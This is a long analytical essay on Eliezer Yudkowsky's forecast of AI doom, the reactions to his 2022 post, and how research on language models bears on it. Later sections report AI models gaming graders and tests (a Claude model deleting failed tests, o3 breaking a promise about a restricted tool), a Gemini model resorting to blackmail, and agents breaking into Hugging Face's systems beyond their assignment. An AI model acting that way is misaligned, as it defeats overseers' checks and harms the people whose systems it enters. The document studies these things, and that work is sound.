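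Yudkowsky gave several reasons for his pessimism in the 2021 discussion, including that safety research had stalled. He said MIRI's program had largely failed, and he thought nearly everyone else was avoiding the hardest problems in favor of projects that were sure to produce a paper. He said Paul Christiano's ideas were all wrong, but that ten more people like him might help. He thought more money would mostly pay for more poor work. A guest replied that people solve big problems by solving many small ones, and Yudkowsky suspected that the guest expected to have more time.

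AI progress had also been faster than he expected. In MIRI's transcript he says he was unpleasantly surprised by how simple a general system could be and how quickly it improved with more computing power. He thought this favored his side of the debate with Hanson, although during the debate he had expected deep insights to matter more than computing power. It also made him think AI might stay near the human level for a while before any foom, but he was not sure this would help. He expected AGI to look something like DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, not like the language model GPT-3, which he thought lacked a way to keep improving with more computing power. The leading systems of 2026 did descend from language models, although developers had added some of the trial-and-error training that programs like MuZero use.

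The third reason was that nobody could understand how these systems worked internally. Omohundro proposed running powerful AI only with a machine-checked proof that it would stay within safe limits. Yudkowsky had once hoped for that kind of reliability too, but now he questioned what such a proof could establish. Engineers could prove that a neural network's rounding errors were small, but those errors were not what made AI dangerous. Omohundro agreed that current methods would be dangerous if scaled up, but he expected better ones to replace them soon.

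Yudkowsky did not trust institutions to hold back. Researchers earned money and status by publishing results that helped others build AGI sooner, and he expected that any secret known to 150 employees would leak. He wanted DeepMind to let its researchers keep discoveries private without losing promotions. The researcher Andrew Critch warned him that pessimism about cooperation could be self-fulfilling, because people who think cooperation is impossible won't attempt it. Yudkowsky added a preface saying that some leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic would probably rather cooperate than destroy the world.

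The log-odds scale gives a rough idea of how strong these reasons would have to be. Lowering the chance of survival from 50% to 1% cuts the odds by a factor of 99. Four independent pieces of bad news could do that if each were about 3.2 times as likely in a world heading for extinction as in one that survives. But Yudkowsky's reasons overlap. Safety research stalled partly because the systems were so hard to understand, and AI progressed quickly partly because researchers kept publishing. Counting them as four independent pieces of evidence would make someone too confident of extinction. Yudkowsky did not explain in either text how much weight he gave each one.

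## How readers reacted to the 2022 post

Yudkowsky published his conclusion in April 2022 and his detailed argument in June, so for two months readers had to take a prediction of near-certain death largely on trust. Some were badly upset, and others accepted his odds but wanted a better way to face them. Others asked whether his record justified that trust.

### What the post did to morale

Nearly all the evidence about morale is anecdotal, and no study isolates the post's effect. One reader wrote in the comments that the post had brought them to tears, and asked for advice on coping. The same reader guessed that 10% to 40% of AI researchers were suffering badly from thinking about doom every day, but admitted they knew little about how researchers felt. A climate activist replied that their movement had learned to reduce burnout, and that people did not need optimism to keep working.

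Jeffrey Ladish, who later founded the AI safety nonprofit Palisade Research, reported that a leading alignment researcher had told him of losing some motivation because of Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail. Ladish was sure the effect was real but unsure how large it was.

So many people wrote about coping that Scammell and DivineMango (2022) collected their essays in *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*. A LessWrong user called TurnTrout argued that people do not live in a story, so a grim forecast does not oblige them to feel grim. Duncan Sabien and Gretta Duleba suggested that people judge themselves by whether they did their best, not by whether humanity survived. Another writer compared a 2% chance of an AI apocalypse with the 1% lifetime chance of dying in a car crash, but this comparison offers little comfort to someone who puts the chance of an apocalypse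 at 99%. The collection is evidence that many people wanted to discuss the subject, but it does not show how many were distressed. Some of its essays are also older than the post.

The best figures come from a survey conducted four years later for a podcast episode by the careers organization 80,000 Hours. The team of Spencer Greenberg, founder of the website ClearerThinking.org, surveyed people working on existential risk, factory farming and other neglected problems. The podcast's host, Rodriguez (2026), also spoke to therapists who treat people in the field. The median of the 80 respondents reported six psychological problems, and 52% said such problems had at least moderately reduced their effectiveness. The most common problem was difficulty switching off from work, which 68% reported, while only 22% reported fear of death.

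Several of these rates are close to those among young academics, who mostly do not work on the end of the world.

| Problem | Greenberg's survey | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% of 302 Australian PhD students had frequent imposter thoughts |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 24% of 23,469 PhD students had significant symptoms of depression |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% of 7,600 postdocs had considered leaving over their mental health |

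The surveys asked different questions, and people who were struggling may have been more likely to answer Greenberg's. Still, insecure jobs and long hours could explain much of the distress, even if Yudkowsky had no influence on it.

The post's effect is also hard to separate from that of other AI news at the time. Google announced its language model PaLM on April 4, 2022, and OpenAI announced the image generator DALL-E 2 two days later. Someone who felt worse that week may have been reacting to the new systems. When Scammell and DivineMango updated their collection in 2023, they said the past year's leaps in AI ability had made it more important than ever.

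### Playing to win, slowing down or leaving

Ladish took his alternative slogan from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is far behind can try to limit the damage, which usually only delays the loss, or can "play to their outs" by working out which cards could still win the game and playing as if one of them will come. Ladish thought this was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's but easier to live with. An online search for "dying with dignity" mostly returned results about terminally ill patients who had chosen to end their lives, whereas he wanted people to picture someone still trying to win.

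Several readers pointed out that a *Magic* player knows which cards are in the deck, while nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. Someone who sees only one way to survive may take terrible risks to pursue it and ruin other ways they had not noticed. One reader added that if a hundred people each played to their own outs, they would often work against each other. Ladish replied that the shortage of people trying to make good plans was a bigger problem than dangerous plans. He also thought that people drawn to destructive schemes tended to carry them out badly. His example was the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, though its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway still killed more than a dozen people.

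Ladish admitted that he did not know of any outs. He suggested looking for new alignment strategies, unusually talented researchers, and policies that would buy time, which safety researchers had mostly neglected. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined that a world war might help, because each side would bomb the other's chip factories. Another discussed smashing all the world's computers, but thought that a world able to agree on that could more easily agree not to build AGI.

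In December 2022 Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, made a fuller case in an essay called "Let's think about slowing down AI". She suspected that people who worried about AI tended to treat any force as either zero or unlimited, so they dismissed a delay that could not last forever or a law that would not stop every dangerous project. This was a good answer to Yudkowsky's question about what a delay is for if everyone dies at the end. A five-year delay is worth having if people might use it to make AI safer.

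*What happens after we bring people into AI safety* describes someone in the San Francisco Bay Area who burned out quickly and left the field to return to a more conventional career. Their colleagues discussed AI safety over lunch, and their housemates worked on AI. Neither this person nor a program manager quoted there blamed Yudkowsky's post. The manager thought that people burned out even without very long hours, because the stakes made it hard to stop thinking about work.

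### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, worried less about the post's wording than about how many people would believe it because Yudkowsky had written it. In June 2022, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who was smart and had thought about AI risk for a long time. His own estimate of existential risk from misaligned AI this century was in the low to middle single digits, which he still considered extremely high. He gave six examples of what he saw as overconfidence:

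- Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would probably cause human extinction.
- In 2001 he apparently believed that his small team would build a superhuman AI, "probably around 2008 or 2010." The team also promoted Flare, a programming language it was designing for the purpose, as able to solve problems that no other language realistically could.
- In the debate with Hanson, he expected a few programmers with little computing power to set off a sudden takeoff.
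- He recalled putting the chance of doom at about 50% when, in Garfinkel's view, the argument for it still had large gaps and depended on a sudden takeoff.
- He relied on "coherence arguments", which start from the fact that others can exploit an agent whose choices are inconsistent, and conclude that a capable AI would act as if it were maximizing a single consistent goal. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah had objected that any behavior at all can be described as maximizing something, so this predicts very little.
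- He had written about his early mistakes on AI safety, but Garfinkel could not find anything about what his failed forecasts had taught him.

Garfinkel also examined some of the reasons behind the forecasts. For example, Yudkowsky had pointed out that a person's genetic information takes up less than a gigabyte. Garfinkel accepted that this might mean a program of about ten million lines could match a human mind, but he objected that it did not show how much computing power the program would need.

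He called his examples "cherry-picked" and said that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He had not read all of the texts in full, and he thought there was about a 50% chance he would have to correct something. He thought a one-sided list was fair in this case because many people already greatly respected Yudkowsky, who often drew attention to his own successful predictions.

Garfinkel feared that newcomers would adopt Yudkowsky's estimate from people who had adopted it from him, and that many people would then seem to have reached it independently. If the estimate was too high, the newcomers would neglect other dangers, suffer needless anxiety and make the field look like a cult. In reflections he added below *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he also mentioned the risk that someone convinced of doom would do something drastic.

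His main evidence that people were deferring was the reaction to the April post, which contained no important new arguments. He could not imagine a similar post by anyone else having nearly as much effect. He was probably right that Yudkowsky's name mattered, although a shocking title and an invitation to talk about fear would also have drawn attention.

### The replies to Garfinkel

One reader, who put the chance of AI doom above 50%, compared the nanotechnology example to digging up someone's high-school essays. Yudkowsky was barely 20 in 1999, and he told readers on his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. The team had also called its 2001 timetable "only a guess." The reader thought Yudkowsky was right in most of the other examples, and that nobody could fairly blame him for not admitting mistakes he did not believe he had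 made. They were confident they could write an even more damaging list about any other leading figure in effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. They wanted Garfinkel to argue directly about the claims he disputed.

Garfinkel replied that he had mentioned Yudkowsky's age twice. He thought a teenager's passing opinion differed from a belief that led someone to found an organization and spend years on it. He also thought the old forecast closely resembled the new one, since in both Yudkowsky predicted that an emerging technology would soon kill nearly everyone. Another reader pointed out that disowning a prediction does not remove it from a person's record, although learning from it should count in their favor.

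The first reader then quoted a passage in which Yudkowsky made fun of "a certain teenaged futurist" who had predicted a nanotechnological war before 2015. Yudkowsky explained there that almost nobody in 1999 put probability distributions on such forecasts. But his own plan of January 2000 had put a 95% probability on a range of dates for nanotechnology, and the range turned out to be wrong.

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but disagreed about how to respond. He considered Yudkowsky one of the few best thinkers on a very hard subject, and wrote that for people who break new ground, "a mixed track record is the price of entry." More cautious people often have cleaner records because they make fewer bold claims. Ngo preferred to correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then give his way of thinking a lot of weight.

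He illustrated this with a project that would be valuable only if Yudkowsky was right about a few key claims. Suppose Yudkowsky thinks this 90% likely and everyone else thinks it 10% likely. A funder who halves Yudkowsky's figure to correct for overconfidence, then gives him 30% of the weight, gets

0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205

The project then looks about twice as valuable as it would to a funder who ignored Yudkowsky. Ngo thought a factor of two rarely changes a funding decision, because so much else is uncertain.

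Shah answered that for some decisions the difference is very large. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, preventing a pandemic that would otherwise cause extinction matters in only one future out of 10,000. If AI is 50% likely to kill everyone, it matters in half of them, so the same work is worth 5,000 times as much. Shah had heard the 99.99% figure only secondhand, and became less sure of it as the discussion went on. Ngo's method works fairly well for deciding which ideas to study, but as Garfinkel had said, someone choosing between AI and other dangers needs to know whether the risk is nearer 5% or 99%.

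Garfinkel later conceded that he had not properly supported his main claim, because he had collected evidence against Yudkowsky's judgment without working out how to weigh it against Yudkowsky's long experience. In hindsight, he would also have explained how he found his examples and might have dropped the one about coherence. He still thought Yudkowsky's record showed a bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions. The nanotechnology forecast supports this view, even though Yudkowsky was young when he made it. It is a reason to distrust his confidence, but it does not show which step of his argument about AI is wrong.

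### Sempere on why high estimates spread

Garfinkel had concentrated on one man's influence, but Nuño Sempere (2023), a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, looked at the whole community in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*. He suspected that the community would produce high estimates of the risk even if everyone in it argued honestly.

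People who find the case for AI doom convincing may spend years improving it, while those who think it is nonsense usually move on to other things, so nobody puts the same effort into the case against. A newcomer comparing the two sides will then find that the pessimists have better answers, whether or not they are right. One of Sempere's colleagues compared this to Christian apologetics, since Christianity has many more full-time defenders than full-time opponents.

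Sempere also noticed that people who moved to the Bay Area often came to think AI was more dangerous. He attributed this partly to social pressure, because he thought leaders there treated high estimates as a sign of rationality. He had taken part in a rationality camp for teenagers and believed that isolating people from their normal lives makes them more receptive to strange ideas, true or false. At a social event, he met someone who gave a 96% chance of doom by 2070 but had done badly on a test of how well their confidence matched their accuracy.

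One reader replied that the field was by then old enough for people to have found most of the important arguments on both sides. They also thought that social pressure outside the community to dismiss the risk was stronger than the pressure inside to accept it. Another reader said they marked down worried experts' estimates of the risk to about 5%, and realized that this could tempt the experts to exaggerate.

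Selection of this kind is a good reason to discount a consensus among people who joined a field because they were worried, but it does not show how large the discount should be. Sempere acknowledged that he was partly arguing against views from 2016 to 2019 that perhaps nobody still held. He gave about a 40% chance that advanced, power-seeking AI would be feasible by 2070 and about a 10% chance of doom, which implies a 25% chance of doom if such AI is feasible. AI progress since 2023 has made his 40% look too low. If he raised it to nearly 100% and kept the 25% conditional estimate, his overall estimate of doom would rise to about 25%, still far from near-certainty.

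### Valentine's test for 2028

Valentine, a LessWrong writer, thought the fear itself might be distorting people's judgment. In 2012 he co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on better reasoning, and left in 2018. He writes that in 2020 he realized he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug."

In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, published in June 2025, Valentine proposed that people reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 arrived and the situation felt "basically like it does today." He said the community had spent about two decades frightening people into action. He wrote that this makes sense in a burning house but not in one slowly sinking into quicksand, because people cannot stay alarmed for decades without wearing themselves out. He still heard people say that the only thing left was to die with dignity, or that there was no point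 in saving for retirement.

Valentine suspected that some people were projecting pain from early childhood onto the world. If so, each new forecast would seem more dire than the last, whatever was happening with AI. He accepted that AI was a real danger and that his explanation would be hard to disprove.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that 2028 was the wrong date. Most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought AGI most likely between about 2032 and 2037, so an uneventful 2028 would not be surprising under about 80% of recorded predictions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, expected AGI sooner. He put the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 at 50%. His estimate had moved about a year later, and he said the change had been "really nice, psychologically". Another LessWrong user said they would work about as hard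 if they expected AGI five years sooner or fifteen years later.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, shows how little a quiet 2028 would prove. Suppose someone gives the near-certain-doom position a 50% chance of being right and thinks that, if it is right, there is a 20% chance of catastrophe before 2028. If nothing happens by then, their confidence should fall to

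(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 44%

Slow progress would be evidence that superintelligence is further away, but would say little about how dangerous it will be when it comes.

By December 2026, thirteen months before the date Valentine had set, the situation looked quite different from June 2025. One commenter had said it would be encouraging if progress in AI methods slowed even as companies used better and better coding software, but AI was instead doing more and more of the leading companies' research. Another had suggested watching those companies' revenues for early signs of a slowdown. Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, from $1.4 billion a year earlier, Fortune reported that November in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

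Unless progress stops abruptly, 2028 will not feel like 2025, and Valentine's condition for reconsidering will not be met. This weakens his suggestion that the sense of growing danger mostly comes from within. But he had said in the comments that he expected the situation to keep looking worse, and he asked what observations would distinguish real danger from emotional distress. Rapid progress alone cannot answer that question, because people can exaggerate a danger that is real and growing.

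## How the pessimists interpreted large language models

From 2020 onward, high pessimists could compare their theory with AI systems that people used, but these were not the kind they had been writing about. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander recalls on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and other early theorists began work before there were any AIs worth aligning. Among other possibilities, they considered an agent that would pursue a built-in goal without further instructions. Large language models, by contrast, are first trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of human-written text. This teaches the model a great deal about human life without giving it an explicit goal in the outside world.

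### Surprise at GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, but it could translate, answer questions and write simple programs after seeing a few examples. The pessimists had expected this kind of ability to come much later. In 2010 Yudkowsky replied "Well said" to a remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English." Rob Bensinger of MIRI later admitted that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to get so good at language before it could match people at science. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett collected both statements in a 2023 essay, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*.

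In July 2020 Yudkowsky worried on Twitter about a conversation in which GPT-3 wrote the lines of a character called John, who kept failing to learn how to tell whether parentheses were balanced. GPT-3 may have been unable to do the task, but Yudkowsky suggested that it might instead have predicted that John would fail, and so seemed less able than it was. In 2023 he built a general argument on this distinction between what a model can do and what the characters it writes can do.

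### The argument with Christiano over smooth progress

In the autumn of 2021 Yudkowsky debated the pace of AI progress with Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the method of training AI on human preferences. MIRI published the discussion that November. Christiano expected smooth progress. He argued that before anyone built an AI that transformed the world, someone would build a slightly worse one that transformed it slightly less, because many companies would compete to profit from each step.

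In 2018 Christiano predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% in recent decades, so even his "slow takeoff" would be faster than the world economy has ever grown.

Yudkowsky thought that crucial abilities could appear suddenly once the last missing piece was in place. He pointed out that human brains are not very different from chimpanzee brains, but only humans have gone to the Moon. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting for science or technology, so it could easily have left large gains undiscovered until late. He expected AI companies to find useful abilities gradually because they look for them all the time. Yudkowsky also doubted that economic changes would provide much warning, since regulations would keep early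 AI out of industries like housing and medicine.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding anything to bet on, because they had similar expectations for the years before the catastrophe Yudkowsky predicted. They did disagree about how likely an AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score in July 2025.

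That result favored Yudkowsky by a ratio of about two to one, which is weak evidence about how an intelligence explosion would go. A DeepMind system had reached the silver-medal score a year earlier, so progress on the contest was fairly gradual. Smooth progress since 2021 has not refuted Yudkowsky's view, because he did not predict the jump would come at this stage.

### Why a model trained on human text need not stop at the human level

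After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting what someone will write can be much harder than writing it, so a model trained on human writing would not necessarily end up about as intelligent as the writers or think much as they did. In another popular account, a researcher known as Janus described language models as "simulators" that could play many different characters.

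Yudkowsky argued that predicting a text may require abilities that its writer did not have. In his example, a web page lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes, as in "8,633, 89, 97". The writer only had to multiply 89 by 97, but a model reads the product first, so it has to factor 8,633 to predict what comes next. With much larger primes, no known method could do this on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time, and Yudkowsky did not expect GPT models to manage it.

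Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. A scientist writes down the results of an experiment after seeing them, while a model has to predict them from the description of the method. A person may spend an hour on a rap verse that the model has to predict one token at a time, with a limited number of computing steps for each. The model also has to predict the mistakes people make. An actress who knew someone well enough to reproduce their errors would not be equally prone to those errors herself.

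The usual way of scoring predictions makes the incentive clear. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its penalty is

−log₂ p

Yudkowsky imagined a person making up nonsense words and ending with "mongo." A model that gave "mongo" a 20% chance would have a penalty of about 2.3 bits, compared with about 15.6 bits if it gave equal chances to 50,000 possible tokens. The speaker incurs no penalty, whatever they say. A model can keep lowering its penalty by learning more about the speaker, and the formula has no cutoff at human-level performance.

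Yudkowsky also thought that, because the task was different from being human, and harder, it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do. Several readers objected to this inference. One pointed out that his title makes a claim about what GPTs are, while his argument covers only what developers train them to do. Another compared the task to predicting what one's own eyes will see next, which would also take more than human intelligence to do perfectly. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly argues that humans are predictors of sensory data in the same sense that AIs are predictors of text.

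A defender thought Yudkowsky meant only that prediction keeps rewarding greater ability after a model reaches the human level, and Yudkowsky confirmed this. The argument works in that form, but it does not show that the resulting mind would be alien, because human concepts may be the most efficient way to predict human writing. By 2024 one reader thought the question no longer mattered in practice, since developers were also training models on synthetic data and human ratings.

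### Barnett's challenge

Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 could usually tell right from wrong and do what people meant, even when their instructions were incomplete. He thought MIRI should therefore admit that one part of alignment had turned out easier than it had said.

Barnett distinguished three possibilities. An AI might understand human values without revealing what it knows. People might have a usable way to find out how good or bad an outcome is, which he called a solution to the "value identification problem." And an AI might care about good outcomes. He argued that GPT-4 came close to solving the value identification problem, because anyone could describe an outcome and get an answer about as sensible as an average person's. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes.

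Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the complexity of human values mattered because someone had to get all of it into the AI's preferences, and getting it into the AI's knowledge was the easy part. He compared Barnett's good news to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which the machine might need but which would not make it work.

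The earlier texts support much of this reply. The 2017 version of MIRI's research agenda says a system smart enough to work out the intended goals might still not pursue them, just as people who know why evolution made sex pleasant still use contraception. Barnett himself agreed that MIRI had never expected AI to remain ignorant of human values.

But MIRI had also said that finding a usable description of those values would be hard. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task." In a 2017 talk, he described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a "pretty realistic" fictional depiction of AI, and blamed the flood on the goal Mickey gave the broom, which left out other things Mickey cared about. He also said the critical work included both how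 an AI learns its objective and how it pursues it.

Yudkowsky had always distinguished between an AI knowing what people value and caring about it, as he said, but Barnett was right that MIRI had expected trouble with more than the caring. Language models have made the *Fantasia* failure much less likely for everyday requests. Nobody has shown that the models' moral judgments would remain reliable if a superintelligence searched every possible future for the one they rated highest. The search might find a bad future that the models mistakenly rated as good.

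A defender of Barnett might say that this sets too high a standard. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that he was asking only for an AI that would not kill literally everyone, not for one with perfect values. An ordinary person's judgment would be enough to rule out killing everyone, provided the AI acted on it.

Other readers restated the dispute in terms of information. Human values may take a very long description, so a machine would be unlikely to acquire them by chance. A language model shortens the description, because a programmer could tell another AI to do whatever the model labels good. Someone replied that an instruction to phone a random person and ask what is good is just as short, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. A critic answered that the person would be slower than the AI and lack context, whereas a language model could be part of the AI and use all its knowledge.

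Another reader thought both sides should compare good goals with bad ones, because a better model of the world makes every goal easier to describe. Suppose it takes 20 bits to point a model toward human values and 15 bits to point it toward pleasing whoever scores its work. If each extra bit halves the chance that training finds a goal, the model is 2⁵, or 32, times as likely to end up with the goal of pleasing the scorer as with human values. These invented numbers illustrate why understanding human values does not by itself make a model likely to adopt them.

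Barnett conceded that GPT-4's good behavior could be fake, but he found it more plausible that alignment, like other things models learn, carries over to new situations. He accepted that smarter AIs might still be hard to align.

### Pope and Belrose on evolution

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, disputed the comparison between training and evolution that MIRI relies on. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope (2023) argued that human values are not especially complex and that deep learning can give them to an AI. He thought training was better compared to what a person learns during one lifetime, because evolution produced a brain that could learn and a reward system to guide it, but did not directly set anyone's adult values.

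Evolution influences the brain's connections only indirectly. The human genome holds about 6 billion bits, and an adult brain has something like 100 trillion connections, or roughly 17,000 for every bit, so genes can't specify what each connection should do. Training, by contrast, adjusts every weight in a neural network according to its effect on the score.

Pope also reinterpreted MIRI's junk food example. He argued that people love ice cream because they ate it and their brains rewarded them, not because some ancient goal went wrong in a new environment. He concluded that AI developers should avoid rewarding behavior they do not want.

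Nora Belrose, who studied the inner workings of neural networks, wrote "AI is easy to control" with Pope in November 2023. They called AI a "white box" because developers can read and change every weight, run the model as often as they like and adjust it whenever it misbehaves. They argued that parents cannot do this with children, yet most children grow up to share many of their parents' values. Pope and Belrose put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%.

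They gave good reasons not to predict the results of training from evolution. But developers can read every weight without knowing what the weights mean, and the scoring process measures only what the model does. If one model behaves well because it has the goals its developers intended, and another because it has worked out what earns a high score, training gives both the same reward. It will not remove the second motive unless the two models at some point behave differently.

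### Odd behavior as evidence

Yudkowsky and Soares made the same problem central to their 2025 book. They cited strange behavior by AI systems as evidence that AI is "grown, not crafted." Their examples included Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney and threatened users in 2023, although nobody at Microsoft had chosen that behavior. In the 2025 LessWrong discussion of MIRI's essay *The Problem*, a defender of the essay complained that one of Anthropic's Claude models was deleting programming tests it had failed instead of fixing its code.

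*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, describes a well-documented case involving supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers, often from another model called the teacher. A version of Google's Gemini trained this way expressed negative emotions, got confused about the date and resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. Removing the training examples that showed the unwanted behavior was often a surprisingly poor remedy.

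Engels and Nanda traced much of the cause of blackmail and date confusion to the teacher. For some small sets of prompts, using a different teacher's answers removed the problem, but leaving the prompts out did not. The researchers still could not identify exactly which examples, or which features of them, passed the behavior on.

This supports the claim that developers do not fully choose what their models become. The developers also found a partial cause and a remedy without understanding every weight. Odd behavior is not enough to prove the book's argument, because a machine can behave unpredictably without having stable goals of its own, let alone goals that would lead it to kill everyone.

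### What OpenAI's o3 learned about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues came closer to measuring a motive in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026). They tested snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the results, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The snapshots came from a run meant to increase the model's abilities, which included no safety training.

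The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, wanted to know whether the model did what its developers intended or what it thought the grader rewarded. They could not just tell it what the grader wanted, because it might disbelieve them or recognize a test. Instead, they made two copies of each snapshot and trained them on invented news articles, papers and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred behavior A and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leaders, preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The measure was

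grader gap = rate of A when the grader prefers A − rate of A when the grader prefers the opposite

The researchers began with harmless matters of coding style, such as which quotation marks to use. A model that ignored both the grader and the other authority would score about zero, and one that always followed the grader would score 100 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to follow the grader rose during RL. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two authorities other than the grader.

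They then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task.

| Stage of RL | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot had broken its promise at a rate close to this 87% before it had seen any of the documents. By default, it seems to have acted much as it would for a grader that rewarded only results. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the shorter account of the study, describes a snapshot whose user asked for a random odd number. A stray note in the prompt suggested that a grader was rewarding even numbers, and the model returned 4.

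The researchers checked the method on models whose preferences they already knew. They trained one model to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On a set of short programming tasks, the largest gap identified the right authority each time. They also tested an open model that others had trained to cheat, and its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

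This is good evidence that RL can make a model care more about its grader, but it comes from one series of models that had not yet had safety training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) reported that the effect did not appear in Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after RL. This shows that RL does not always produce the effect, but Olmo 3 is far less capable than o3, so reward-seeking may appear only in stronger models or after more RL.

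### Why a trait can spread without anyone rewarding it

A mathematical tool from evolutionary biology helps explain how a model could pick up such habits. If z shows whether an attempt has some trait and w shows how strongly training reinforces that attempt, a simple form of the Price equation says that

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / average of w

Suppose half of a model's attempts show a habit, and attempts succeed 60% of the time with it and 40% without it. If training keeps only the successes, the covariance between the habit and being kept is 0.05, and the share of attempts kept is 0.5. The habit therefore rises by 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1, from 50% of attempts to 60%. It spreads because it is correlated with success, even if it doesn't cause success.

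*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows, in a very simple simulated learner, that training can spread traits that merely accompany success. The researchers rewarded only the quality of the learner's actions, but gave some actions a trait that did not affect the reward. The trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative. If no action had the trait to begin with, training could not create it. Evolution can also spread traits this way, although Pope was right that it differs from training in important ways.

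In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a broader framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. A trick that helps with one task in a hundred is reinforced only on that task, while working out what the grader rewards can help on all of them.

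*Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis using a toy model. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still become dominant if the training is varied enough. This weakens the hope that more varied training will fix the problem, though sincerely trying to do what people want also works in many settings, as long as graders reward it.

### What METR found about the agents' motive

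In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days on its premises examining the agents' behavior. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another.

The resulting report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer." Many of the agents had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They joined the attack although they recognized that it was outside their assignment. Some also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the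 others, which is hard to explain if each agent cared only about its own score.

The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable, and their data lacked a small part of the relevant activity. Still, the incident happened outside any experiment on reward-seeking, and the behavior of the agents in the incident resembled what Højmark and colleagues had measured. METR did not find that these agents wanted to harm people or take over anything for its own sake.

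### Whether present models could count against the position

High pessimists and their critics can each claim some of this evidence.

| Finding | High pessimists | Optimists such as Pope and Belrose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 understood what people meant | Expected this of a superintelligence, but not so early | Would expect it |
| o3 increasingly followed its grader | Would expect models to learn a stand-in for what developers want | Could blame poor grading, but would not expect a growing interest in the grader itself |
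| Agents broke rules to improve their scores | Would expect it, and worse from stronger agents | Would expect it to be rare and correctable |

The o3 result is a particular problem for Pope, who had worked on shard theory. That theory holds that training tends to produce many separate habits and desires, each tied to certain situations, rather than a general drive for reward. But the result also fits imperfectly with the strangest goals that high pessimists describe. An AI that follows its grader has learned something close to what its trainers rewarded, and better grading should improve its behavior for as long as it believes someone is grading it.

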